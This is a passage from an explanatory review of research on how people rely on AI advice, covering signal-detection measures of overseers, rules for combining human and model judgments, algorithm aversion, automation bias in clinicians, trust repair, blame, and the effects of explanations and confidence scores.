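Guo and colleagues applied this method to three published experiments. In one, by Bansal and colleagues, people answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with the help of an AI about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues had suggested that explanations did not help because they led people to over-rely on the AI. Guo and colleagues confirmed that people followed the AI too often, but found that this reduced their performance only slightly. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. In another experiment, by Lai and Tan, the AI was much better than the participants at spotting fake hotel reviews. Even an ideal decision-maker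 would have gained little from the human answers, so the experiment could hardly have produced synergy.

The standard design records people's first answer before showing them the advice, which might change how they use it. In the remaining experiment, Fogliato and colleagues compared participants who answered before seeing the AI's prediction with those who saw it at once. Participants predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested, and there was no clear difference in accuracy between the two groups. Guo and colleagues thought this conclusion should be re-examined, because the best attainable results differed between the groups.

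### Oversight as signal detection

An overseer who only has to spot a system's errors faces much the same problem as a radar operator looking for aircraft on a noisy screen. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) therefore applies signal detection theory, which separates sensitivity (how well the overseer can tell wrong outputs from right ones) from response bias (how readily the overseer objects, whatever the output).

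Suppose an overseer reviews 100 wrong recommendations and 900 right ones, and flags 69 of the wrong ones and 279 of the right ones. The hit rate is 69 per cent and the false-alarm rate is 31 per cent. The usual measure of sensitivity, d′, is the hit rate's position on the normal curve minus the false-alarm rate's position. Here it is 0.5 − (−0.5), or 1.

The bank then demands a written justification for every flag. The overseer becomes more cautious, and flags 50 wrong recommendations and 144 right ones. Sensitivity is still 1, because the rates of 50 and 16 per cent correspond to z-scores of 0 and −1. Only the response bias has changed. The overseer raises about half as many false alarms, but misses 50 errors instead of 31. If training then helped the overseer catch 84 errors with the same 144 false alarms, sensitivity would rise to 2. A manager who counted only flags would see the total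 go from 348 to 194 to 228, and could not tell which change had improved the overseer's judgment.

The same analysis applies to the 100 loan decisions if keeping the first answer counts as flagging the model's advice as wrong. The officer flags half of the wrong advice and half of the right advice, so sensitivity is zero.

A change in response bias can look like an improvement. If the officer switched in three quarters of disagreements instead of half, still choosing blindly which ones, correct decisions would rise from 75 to an average of 77.5, because the model is right more often than the officer. Something similar may have happened in the experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026). Adding explanations to the advice raised measured appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but did not measurably help people tell right advice from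 wrong. They correctly overrode wrong advice 40.0 per cent of the time without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them, a difference that was not statistically significant.

*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations that included examples led to higher relative AI reliance than explanations based on features of the case, but lower relative self-reliance than no explanation. This looks more like a greater willingness to switch answers than better judgment, although the two comparisons involve different groups.

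Sensitivity also depends on working conditions. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists poorly designed interfaces, too little time and lack of training among the things that prevent overseers from noticing signs of trouble. Applying the theory also requires an agreed standard for what counts as an error, which is harder to find for fairness than for accuracy. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) discusses an example from Langer and colleagues in which a hiring system invites four of ten men to interview but three of ten women. The women's rate is 75 per cent of the men's. This may count as unfair by the system provider's standard, but overseers or their supervisors often have to decide whether it is. If they disagree, nobody can say whether an overseer who let the result stand missed an error.

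### Why no fixed rule for combining judgments is safe

If officers are poor at choosing when to switch, a bank might instead use a formula to combine their estimates with the model's, such as averaging the two or following whichever is more confident. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2025), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, proved that such formulas are not guaranteed to work.

The theorem concerns two or more judges, human or machine, who estimate the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. Their estimates are calibrated in the statistical sense: of the applicants a judge gives an 80 per cent chance of repaying, 80 per cent do repay. A fixed rule with no element of chance turns these estimates alone into a yes or a no, and all errors count equally. To do at least as well as the least accurate judge in every possible setting, the rule must in effect always follow the same judge.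 The only real exception is when another judge is completely certain.

Sensible rules can fail. In a small example, an officer and a model estimate the chance that each of 100 applicants will repay.

| Officer's estimate | Model's estimate | Applicants | Applicants who repay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 40 | 40 |
| 80% | 40% | 10 | 0 |
| 40% | 80% | 10 | 0 |
| 40% | 40% | 40 | 20 |

The officer and the model are both calibrated. The officer gives 50 applicants an 80 per cent chance of repaying, and 40 of them repay. The officer gives the other 50 a 40 per cent chance, and 20 repay. The model's totals are the same, and each alone predicts 70 outcomes correctly. They disagree on 20 applicants, none of whom repays. The average of their estimates for these applicants is 60 per cent, so an averaging rule wrongly predicts that all 20 will repay. It gets only 60 of the 100 outcomes right, fewer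 than either the officer or the model alone. Following the more confident of the two gives the same result, because 80 per cent is further from 50 per cent than 40 per cent is.

A bank with records of past disagreements could do much better by learning to predict default whenever the two judges disagree. It would then get 80 right, which is synergy. But at another bank, two equally well-calibrated judges might disagree only about applicants who go on to repay, and the same rule would do worse than either of them. Knowing how well calibrated each judge is helps a bank decide how far to trust that judge alone, but not which one to believe when they disagree.

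The theorem therefore shows that calibrated estimates alone cannot guarantee synergy. It doesn't show that people and AI cannot achieve synergy in a particular setting, or how often they fail to. Most studies have not found synergy, according to a meta-analysis that Peng and colleagues cite. The theorem leaves room for methods that learn from data on both judges and the outcomes. It doesn't cover judges known to make their errors independently, as in Condorcet's jury theorem, where a majority vote is more accurate than any one juror. It also doesn't apply to an officer who reopens the file after a disagreement, since that brings in information beyond the two estimates.

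The exception for certainty suggests a division of labour in which the model decides and the officer overrides only obvious mistakes, such as a score based on another customer's file. Being 95 per cent sure is not enough for the guarantee, because the officer may be much less reliable in the cases where the model disagrees.

### Whether participants could have known the right answer

All these measures compare people with a standard, but it is unfair to call people biased for missing a standard they could not have met. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2025) argue in *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* that an experiment can show flawed judgment only if a perfectly rational participant could have worked out the best decision from the information provided. Taking an umbrella because rain is likely, for example, is not a mistake even if the day stays dry.

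Hullman and colleagues examined 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions. Of these, 39 drew conclusions about flaws in human decisions, but only ten of the 39 gave participants enough information to support such conclusions in at least one version of the experiment.

They illustrate the problem with an imaginary study in which people decide whether to book flights. An AI predicts delays, and participants lose 50 cents for each delayed flight they book and each on-time flight they pass up. They know the AI is 80 per cent accurate, but not how often flights are delayed. If explanations lead people to follow more of the AI's wrong predictions, the researchers might conclude that explanations cause over-reliance.

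The missing information can reverse the best decision. Suppose the AI is right about 80 per cent of delayed flights and 80 per cent of punctual ones. If half of all flights are delayed, a warning is right 80 per cent of the time, and participants should heed it. If only one flight in ten is delayed, the AI correctly warns about eight flights in every 100 and wrongly warns about 18, so a warning is right only 31 per cent of the time, and participants should usually book anyway. Participants also see "the model's confidence in its prediction", but this would be enough to decide only if they knew it meant the chance that the particular prediction was right.

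When participants have enough information, researchers can look for the source of their errors. Hullman and colleagues distinguish four sources: people may start with wrong beliefs about how common an outcome is, misread the display, fail to update their beliefs correctly, or choose badly given what they believe. Hullman and colleagues recommend that researchers tell participants how their decisions will be scored, use the same scoring to pay participants and to analyze results, and compare those results with the best anyone could have achieved.

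By this standard, the hotel-review experiment is hard to interpret. Schemmer and colleagues told participants that they would earn 12 cents for each correct answer, but not how accurate the AI was. The AI was right on 86 per cent of reviews in general but only half of those in the experiment. Participants got feedback on two practice reviews and none after that, so they had little basis for deciding how often to switch. Their reluctance to switch may have been reasonable, given that they knew almost nothing about the AI.

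*Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* objects that the stricter standard treats studies outside its framework as merely descriptive, and so excludes large-world decisions like the hiker's.

Researchers have not settled on common measures. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* found that, of the 22 papers it reviewed, 16 reported the accuracy of final decisions, 13 measured over-reliance, ten relative AI reliance, nine relative self-reliance and eight under-reliance. An intervention can appear successful in one experiment and useless in another partly because the researchers measured different things. Twenty of the papers tested lay people or crowd workers, and seven used simulated AI. Most studied single decisions with a fixed right answer, but people increasingly ask generative AI for text and plans that can be partly right, or right for one user and wrong for another.

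## Experiments on rejecting good advice and following bad advice

Two sets of experiments from the 2010s shaped research on when people take a machine's advice, and they seem to contradict each other. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked people to predict how well MBA students would do from details in their applications, or to rank American states by number of departing airline passengers. A statistical model did the same tasks. Before the main task, some participants saw how accurate the model's predictions were, some saw how accurate a person's were (often their own), and others saw both or neither. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's future predictions or the person's.

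Participants who had watched the model make predictions were less likely to choose it, even if they had just seen it beat the person. Avoiding the model reduced accuracy, because human predictions had 15 to 29 per cent more error than the model's in the student task and 90 to 97 per cent more in the airline task. But the model still made visible mistakes, and participants lost confidence in it faster than in a person who made the same mistakes.

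Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019). In one experiment, 202 people estimated a stranger's weight from a photograph and could revise their answer after seeing a second estimate. Everyone saw the same second estimate, but some believed it came from an algorithm and others believed it came from people. On average, participants moved 45% of the way toward the estimate when they believed it came from an algorithm and 30% when they believed it came from people, a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations. Predictions about hit songs and romantic attraction gave similar results.

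The two findings can both be true. Logg's participants had not seen the algorithm make a mistake, and they were comparing its advice with advice from other people. Dietvorst's participants turned against the model after seeing its errors, and many were choosing between its forecasts and their own. When Logg and colleagues had people choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own, the preference for the algorithm weakened. Even in the photograph experiment, where people gave the algorithm's estimate a weight of 0.45, they gave slightly more weight to their own first guess. Professionals who regularly made forecasts discounted the algorithm more than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result.

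Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey later found that people are much more willing to use a model if they have a little control over its predictions. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), participants predicted students' scores on a standardised test. About a third chose to use a model when they had to accept its predictions unchanged, compared with roughly three quarters when they could adjust them slightly. The size of the permitted adjustment made little difference. A bank that let its officers move a credit score by a few points could therefore expect them to use the model more. This would help if the model is good, but officers would probably use a bad model more too.

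### When people prefer a machine

Qin and colleagues (2025), in *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, looked for a pattern in 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. They propose that people consider whether AI is more capable than humans at a task, and whether the task requires attention to the individual. People preferred AI only where it seemed more capable and personal treatment seemed unnecessary, by an average of 0.27 standard deviations. In all other cases they preferred humans, by an average of 0.50 standard deviations.

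Both effects are modest. If ratings follow a normal curve, a difference of 0.27 means that a randomly chosen rating of the AI is higher than a randomly chosen rating of the human about 58 per cent of the time. With a difference of 0.50 in the other direction, the human's rating is higher about 64 per cent of the time.

MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025) illustrates the pattern with people who readily use AI to forecast stock trends but want a human doctor to check for skin cancer, even if the AI is more accurate. A loan can fall into either category, because the loan officer may see it as a routine calculation from income and debts, while an applicant who has just changed jobs may think the case needs individual attention.

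In *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, Qin and colleagues use "aversion" for any preference for humans over AI, even where the AI seems less capable and preferring a human may be good judgment. The better evidence of aversion comes from contexts where AI seemed more capable but people wanted personal treatment. In those contexts, people preferred humans by 0.43 standard deviations in a supplementary analysis that excluded outliers. Even this preference may not be a mistake, since patients can value a doctor's attention for its own sake.

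The framework predicts averages much better than single studies. In the same analysis, the 80 per cent prediction interval for contexts that favour AI ran from −0.14 to 0.67, so a new study of such a context could well find a slight preference for humans. Appreciation was also stronger in what people said than in what they did.

Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not All AI Is Created Equal*, find a small average aversion to AI that has declined over time. The effects are smaller in more realistic studies, which suggests that artificial experiments exaggerate how much people would avoid AI in practice. The decline would fit Qin's account if people now consider AI more capable at more tasks. Better technology alone would do less to reduce aversion to AI in decisions that people want treated as personal.

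### Professionals and planted errors

Whether doctors notice when AI is wrong matters more to a patient than whether they like it. Researchers test whether doctors notice by planting errors in the advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms using BI-RADS, a standard set of categories that helps doctors decide what to do next. The radiologists saw a suggested category for each mammogram, which they believed came from an AI system. All ten suggestions in the training set were correct, but 12 of the 40 that followed were wrong.

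| Radiologists' experience | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced group averaged more than 15 years of experience, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). They resisted the wrong suggestions best but still got more than half of those cases wrong. At these rates, an inexperienced reader would get about 25 of the 40 test images right and a very experienced reader 28 or 29. Copying every suggestion would give 28. Inexperienced readers would do worse than copying because they also misjudged a fifth of the images with correct suggestions.

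Diagnostic Imaging pointed out that the experiment did not include readings without AI for comparison. Some of the 12 images might have misled the radiologists anyway, so the fall from 80 to 20 per cent cannot all be attributed to the advice.

AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a small study by Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham. Ten readers assessed 60 cases without help and then, six weeks later, assessed the same cases with a commercial AI tool. For cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) was 71 per cent unaided and 39 per cent with the AI. The cancers were the same both times, so their difficulty cannot explain the drop. Eye-tracking showed that readers made slightly fewer and shorter fixations on these images when they had the AI.

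For healthy cases that the AI had wrongly marked as suspicious, the readers' specificity (the share they correctly cleared) rose from 21 to 39 per cent. The harm in this study came instead from omission errors. Readers can examine and dismiss a wrong mark, but they have no sign that anything needs checking when the AI misses a cancer.

Advice from language models can mislead doctors too. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians, who had all completed 20 hours of training in how to use AI and evaluate its output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers left the recommendations unmodified for one group and inserted errors into three of the six for the other.

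Blinded reviewers scored the physicians' reasoning at an average of 84.9 per cent in the group with sound advice and 73.3 per cent in the group with flawed advice, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. Half of the recommendations in the flawed-advice group were sound, so if scores on those cases were unaffected, the flawed recommendations lowered scores by about 28 points. About 70 per cent of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. The physicians had been trained and were free to ignore the advice, but this was not enough to protect them from its flaws. The trial had no group without AI, however, so it cannot show whether physicians with flawed advice did worse than they would have alone.

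Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, gave 59 nurses and nine physicians 21 short cases each, with a recommendation that they could accept or reject. Ten recommendations were correct and 11 were wrong. Participants learned after every case whether the recommendation had been correct, and won or lost points accordingly. They accepted 374 of 748 wrong recommendations, exactly half, and rejected 112 of 680 correct ones, or 16 per cent. (The second figure includes 26 cases in which time ran out before the participant answered.)

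They made the right choice 66 per cent of the time, whereas accepting every recommendation would have been right only 48 per cent of the time, so they were not accepting advice blindly. If a rejection counts as flagging an error, their signal-detection sensitivity was about 1. Someone with the same sensitivity and no leaning towards accepting or rejecting would have been right about 69 per cent of the time. Their leaning towards acceptance therefore lowered their accuracy by only about three percentage points, and most of their mistakes came from difficulty in telling good recommendations from bad ones.

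Experiments that plant errors in advice show how people react to bad advice, but they can make an AI system look more harmful than it would be in use if the planted errors are more frequent than its real ones. Suppose a doctor is right in 75 per cent of cases alone, 90 per cent with correct advice and 40 per cent with wrong advice. If 30 per cent of the advice is wrong, as in Dratsch's test set, the doctor is right in 75 per cent of cases, the same as without advice. The figure rises to 85 per cent if only 10 per cent of the advice is wrong, and falls to 65 per cent if half is wrong. This assumes that the doctor is equally alert at every error rate, although people may check less carefully when errors are rare.

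Clinical studies as a whole look more favourable. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026) found in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* that 121 of 140 studies reported positive results, though they warn that these cover outcomes as different as accuracy and user acceptance. Sánchez (2026) concludes in *Augmentation or erosion?* that randomised trials show real benefits in detection tasks such as breast screening, while the evidence of harm comes from single studies or weaker designs and does not establish how large or lasting the harm is.

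### The dermatologists who kept their own answers

Professionals do not always defer to AI. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) showed each of 223 dermatologists 24 images of skin lesions. The dermatologists rated each lesion from 0 (definitely benign) to 100 (definitely malignant), saw a simulated AI's rating, and could then change their own. The researchers told them the AI was 80 per cent accurate, and made it wrong on five of the 24 images.

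| First answer | AI's advice | Cases | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 2,853 | 2,847 |
| Right | Wrong | 569 | 487 |
| Wrong | Right | 1,384 | 139 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 546 | 3 |
| Total | | 5,352 | 3,476 |

The dermatologists got 64 per cent of answers right before seeing the AI's advice and 65 per cent after. They would have got 79 per cent right by always adopting the AI's answer. They switched to the AI's answer in only 10 per cent of the cases where they were wrong and it was right (relative AI reliance), and kept their own in 86 per cent of the cases where they were right and it was wrong (relative self-reliance).

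Küper and colleagues report that the dermatologists relied more on correct advice than on incorrect advice. Their weight of advice was higher for correct advice, but only by about 0.1 standard deviations, and the case counts show the opposite pattern. The dermatologists adopted right answers from the AI 10 per cent of the time, but gave up their own right answers 14 per cent of the time when the AI was wrong.

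The scoring may explain some of this discrepancy. An answer counted as right only if it was 40 or below for a benign lesion, or 61 or above for a malignant one. A dermatologist who moved from 38 to 45 on a benign lesion after bad advice therefore went from right to wrong by shifting seven points. If a dermatologist moved from 75 to 50 on the same lesion after good advice, the answer still counted as wrong despite the 25-point shift.

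The contrast with the nurses is also smaller than it appears, because the two studies measured different things. The nurses gave no answer before they saw the advice, so the 50 per cent who accepted wrong recommendations include people who would have made the same mistake alone. The 14 per cent figure for dermatologists excludes such people. If they are included, the dermatologists did no better than the nurses. Their final answers were wrong in 625 of the 1,115 cases where the AI was wrong (56 per cent), mostly because their first answers had been wrong too.

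But they made less use of good advice. Their final answer was wrong in 30 per cent of the cases where the AI was right, while the nurses' group rejected 16 per cent of correct recommendations. Several differences between the studies could explain this.

Expertise is the most obvious factor. The dermatologists had an average of 15 years' experience and were doing a task from their own field. Those with more experience trusted the AI less and were more likely to keep their own answers, but they were no more accurate than their less experienced colleagues. Their experience therefore gave them little reason to ignore a system that was right more often than they were. Logg's professional forecasters made the same mistake. Expertise was more useful in Dratsch's experiment, where the most experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions about twice as well as the least experienced.

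The design of the task may matter as much. The dermatologists had to commit to a rating before they saw the AI's, and changing it meant admitting a mistake, at least to themselves. The nurses could accept the diagnosis they were given with a single click. To refuse it, they needed some reason to think it was wrong, though they didn't have to find a better one.

Some advice is also easier to check. A radiologist can look again at a spot the system has marked, but to check a fluent diagnosis, a nurse may need medical knowledge that the case description does not supply. People are more likely to defer to AI when its output is hard to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. The dermatologists had only an image and a number, so they could neither question the AI's reasoning nor be persuaded by it.

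The planted error rates do not explain the difference between the two groups well. The dermatologists' AI was wrong on 21 per cent of images and the nurses' on 52 per cent of cases, so if trust had been calibrated, the dermatologists would have relied on their AI more than the nurses did on theirs. Nobody has varied expertise, task format and error rate in a single experiment with these groups, so how much each contributes is uncertain.

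### How errors damage trust, and what repairs it

Dietvorst's participants lost confidence after seeing a model's mistakes. Choudhury and colleagues tracked trust case by case. Their participants rated each recommendation from 1 to 7, and the ratings combined trust, perceived transparency and willingness to act on the advice. The first four recommendations were correct, and by the fourth the average rating in one group had reached 5.38. It fell to 3.56 at the fifth, which was wrong.

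Participants gave this rating before they learned that the recommendation was wrong, so the fall cannot have been a reaction to the feedback. The rating probably fell because the advice looked less plausible, but 28 of the 68 participants still accepted it. Those 28 may have doubted the recommendation without having a better answer, or the doubts may have come mostly from participants who did not accept it.

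Over the remaining cases, trust declined in one group and stayed roughly level in the other. The experiment cannot show why, because the groups saw different cases and received right and wrong advice in different orders, and only one group had a time limit. Choudhury and colleagues also cite work by Rittenberg and colleagues in which trust was hard to rebuild after a period of poor performance, and sometimes fell while the system was improving.

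Early errors can do lasting damage because people stop gathering evidence. Suppose a new lending model makes four mistakes in its first 20 decisions. An officer who initially treats every accuracy rate as equally likely should estimate the model's accuracy at 77 per cent after all 20, whatever order the mistakes come in. But if the four mistakes come first, the estimate after them is only 17 per cent, and an officer who then gives up on the model never sees the 16 correct decisions that follow. If the mistakes come last, the officer has already seen 16 correct decisions and is more likely to continue.

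Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson (2006) found that people trust an automated aid less when it fails at tasks they find easy. This reaction is sensible with a colleague, because a person who fails at easy tasks will probably fail at harder ones. It is less reliable with machines, whose strengths and weaknesses differ from ours. A lending model may misread a payslip that any loan officer could understand and still predict defaults better than the officer.

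Experiments on repairing trust have mostly used robots and simple automated aids. Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2015) put 319 people through a simulated office evacuation with a robot guide that made a mistake. The robot could apologise, promise to do better or give additional reasons to trust it. Each could restore trust if the robot did it when asking people to follow it again, but none worked immediately after the mistake. Trust is harder to repair after repeated failures. In an experiment by Esterwood and Robert (2023), a robot co-worker kept making mistakes. Apologies, explanations and promises all failed to fully restore its perceived trustworthiness, and denials worked worst.

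Restoring people's trust in an automated aid can lead them to rely on it too much. Dzindolet and colleagues (2003) tested an aid for spotting camouflaged soldiers in photographs. After seeing it make mistakes, participants distrusted even a reliable aid, unless the researchers had explained why it might err. The explanation increased trust and reliance even when they were unwarranted.

When a bank explains a wrongful refusal to its officers, it therefore has to do more than reassure them. If it tells them that the model misjudges people who have recently changed jobs, they know which cases to check and can keep using the model for the rest. Saying only that all models make mistakes may restore their trust without making it better calibrated. Evidence that the bank has fixed the fault would justify more trust, provided someone has tested the new version.

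### Control and blame

People may also reject or follow advice for reasons that have little to do with its accuracy, such as a wish to stay in control. Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014) let people bet either on themselves or on a partner to answer a quiz question correctly. Given their beliefs about their own and their partner's chances, participants would have maximised their expected earnings by betting on themselves 56 per cent of the time, but they did so 65 per cent of the time. The average participant was willing to give up 8 to 15 per cent of expected earnings to keep control. The partner was human, so some of what looks like aversion to algorithms may be a reluctance to depend on anyone else. That reluctance would also explain why Dietvorst's participants valued the right to make even tiny adjustments.

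Fear of blame can lead people to rely on AI too much or too little. Irlenbusch lists both blame shifting and defensive rejection among the ways reliance on AI can go wrong. An officer might accept a recommendation so they can say the computer decided, or reject it for fear of having to defend a decision nobody can explain.

Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor who had received advice from an AI system and then made a treatment decision that harmed a patient. When the AI had recommended standard care, participants judged the doctor less liable for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When the AI had recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice did not similarly reduce the doctor's judged liability. Doctors who anticipate these reactions have a reason to follow AI advice whether or not they trust it. However, the participants read short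 scenarios, whereas a real jury would hear expert witnesses and argument.

Delegating to a machine can also make misconduct easier. In experiments by Köbis and colleagues (2025), participants reported the outcome of a die roll and earned more for higher numbers. About 95 per cent were honest when they reported the outcome themselves. When they could have a machine report for them by setting its goal somewhere between accuracy and profit, fewer than one in five were honest. Setting a goal let them profit from a lie without telling it or explicitly asking for it. This fits the finding that people felt less responsible for simulated drone strikes when AI assisted them.

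Blame could lead a loan officer to follow bad advice or reject good advice. Suppose the bank penalises an officer three times as heavily for a wrong decision made by overriding the model as for one made by following it. An officer who wants to minimise the expected penalty will override only if the model has less than a 25 per cent chance of being right. If that chance is 30 per cent, the expected penalty is 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 for following the model and 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 for overriding it, so the officer will follow advice that is more than twice as likely to be wrong as right. If the bank reversed the penalties, the same officer would reject advice with a 70 per cent chance of being right. The officer may know exactly how reliable the model is in both cases, so better calibrated trust would not change these decisions unless the bank also changed the penalties.

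## Experiments on explanations, confidence scores and feedback

A bank can change the penalties its officers face, but designers of decision tools more often change what officers see and when they see it. They attach an explanation or a confidence score to each recommendation, ask officers to make their own decision before seeing the recommendation, or tell them later whether it was right. These measures are all meant to help people tell good recommendations from bad ones, but several of them mainly change how many recommendations people accept.

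### Explanations

An explanation gives a loan officer reasons to check. Suppose a model recommends refusing an applicant, mainly because they started their current job recently. If the file shows that the applicant left one hospital for a senior post at another, the officer can discount that factor and approve the loan. This only works if officers examine the reasons. Officers who treat the presence of reasons as a sign that the model is competent will accept more of its recommendations, whether they are right or wrong.

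Many early studies found that explanations improved decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, pointed out that the AI in those studies was much more accurate than the participants, so anything that made people accept more advice would have raised their scores. In Lai and Tan's experiment with fake hotel reviews, for example, people were right 51 per cent of the time on their own and 75 per cent with the AI's help, but the AI alone was right 87 per cent of the time.

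Bansal and colleagues therefore matched the AI's accuracy to people's in their experiments, including the LSAT experiment that Guo and colleagues later re-analysed. The 1,626 participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered LSAT questions. Some saw the AI's recommendation with a confidence score. Others also saw an explanation, such as the words in a review that most influenced the AI.

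On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82 per cent of the time and the AI 84 per cent. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence score reached 89 per cent, better than either alone, and those who also saw an explanation reached 88 per cent. Explanations brought no significant gain on the other tasks either. On the beer reviews and LSAT questions, explaining the recommended answer raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, so the effects roughly cancelled out.

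Bansal and colleagues also tried adding reasons for the second most likely answer whenever the AI's confidence was low. Participants then agreed with these recommendations less often, but their accuracy did not improve significantly; extra doubt helps only when the recommendation is wrong.

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that such disappointing results occur because people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit, and most explanations are about as hard to check as the task is to do. Suppose the lending model is wrong in one case in five, and each mistake later gives the officer 30 minutes of extra work. Accepting every recommendation unchecked then adds an average of six minutes per case. If a check takes ten minutes, with or without the explanation, the officer will accept every recommendation.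 An explanation that cuts the check to three minutes makes checking worthwhile, provided it catches the mistakes. Even a ten-minute check would be worthwhile if each mistake led to an hour of extra work.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this account with mazes. A simulated AI recommended one of four exits and was right 80 per cent of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's route drawn on the maze, and when the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall. In the first experiment, with 340 people, the drawn route did not reduce over-reliance in small and medium mazes, but it did in the largest, 50 squares by 50. In later experiments, explanations reduced over-reliance more when they were easier to follow. A drawn route is easier to check than a list of directions such as "left, up, right". Higher pay for correct answers also reduced over-reliance.

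These mazes are close to a best case for explanations, because anyone who checks that a route reaches the exit without crossing a wall knows that the exit is right. Checking the factors behind a credit score doesn't give the same proof. An officer can confirm that an applicant changed jobs two months ago and still not know whether the applicant will default.

Newer results also vary with the task. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) first gave 27 people visual puzzles with a missing panel to choose. Participants answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, and finally saw an explanation, either in words or as a heatmap of the picture. After they saw the AI's answer, their accuracy rose from 37 to 50 per cent, but their average confidence did not rise. After the explanation, confidence rose from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5, while accuracy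 stayed about the same, at 49 per cent.

Cohen and colleagues then gave LSAT questions to 80 people in four groups. The AI was right on six of the ten questions.

| What participants saw | Chose the AI's answer when it was right | Found the right answer when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
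| Answer and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and a language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The language model's explanations helped people both to accept right answers and to correct wrong ones, so the gain cannot come only from a greater willingness to accept advice. People who saw these explanations were the only group to beat the AI's own 60 per cent accuracy, though even they missed more than half of its mistakes. The effort of checking may explain the contrast with the puzzles, since a reader can compare a written argument directly with a written question but has to match a verbal account of shapes to the picture. That does not explain why the experts' explanations helped less, but their brevity may be part of the reason. Cohen and colleagues took them from the earlier LSAT experiment, for which Bansal and colleagues had cut them to two sentences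 at most. With only 20 people in each group, the result needs repeating.

Extra detail can also do harm. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, explanations did not measurably help people tell right advice from wrong. Participants who saw separate advice for each type of data, instead of one combined recommendation, were less likely to override wrong advice. Irlenbusch describes an experiment by Schmidt and colleagues in which highlighted keywords or confidence scores reduced people's trust in a system for classifying film reviews when the system's logic looked strange to them. A model can be accurate for reasons that look strange, so officers who see those reasons may reject good advice.

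### Confidence scores

A confidence score is an estimate of how likely a particular recommendation is to be right. Scores are calibrated if, for example, 80 per cent of the recommendations scored at 80 per cent are correct. In theory, an officer can then follow the model when the score is high and rely more on the file when the score is low.

Calibration alone does not make a score useful. A model that is right in 80 of 100 cases could attach a score of 80 per cent to every recommendation. The score would be perfectly calibrated, but it would not help the officer decide which files to check. (Chatbots often express confidence in words instead of numbers, which raises further problems.)

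Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 people to predict from census data whether somebody earned more than $50,000 a year. After making their own prediction, participants could keep it or use the AI's. Half of them saw a confidence score, worded as the number of times out of ten that the AI was right about similar people. When the AI's confidence was above 80 per cent, this half used its predictions more often than the other half, who used them about equally often at every level of confidence. The scores therefore improved the calibration of trust, but final decisions were no more accurate.

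The likely reason is that the same cases were hard for both the participants and the AI. Participants were right 65 per cent of the time and the AI 75 per cent, and the AI was more accurate at every level of confidence. When the AI was confident, most people already agreed with it, so showing the score could change few decisions. When the AI was not confident, the participants' own judgment was still no better than the AI's.

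To benefit from a low confidence score, an officer needs some knowledge that the model lacks. Zhang and colleagues tried to create this situation by training a second model without data on marital status and telling participants that it lacked this information. The second model was almost as accurate as the first (83 per cent against 84), so the extra information gave participants very little advantage. A follow-up found no benefit from explanations, but it had only nine new participants.

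People may also underuse an informative score. In another experiment with visual puzzles, the group that saw the AI's probabilities got 60.5 per cent of answers right. Cohen and colleagues then applied a simple rule to the same data, taking the AI's answer when its highest probability was far enough ahead of the next and otherwise keeping the participant's. This would have got 69.5 per cent right. But they worked out the rule after the experiment, so it may fail on other cases, as the theorem by Peng and colleagues implies.

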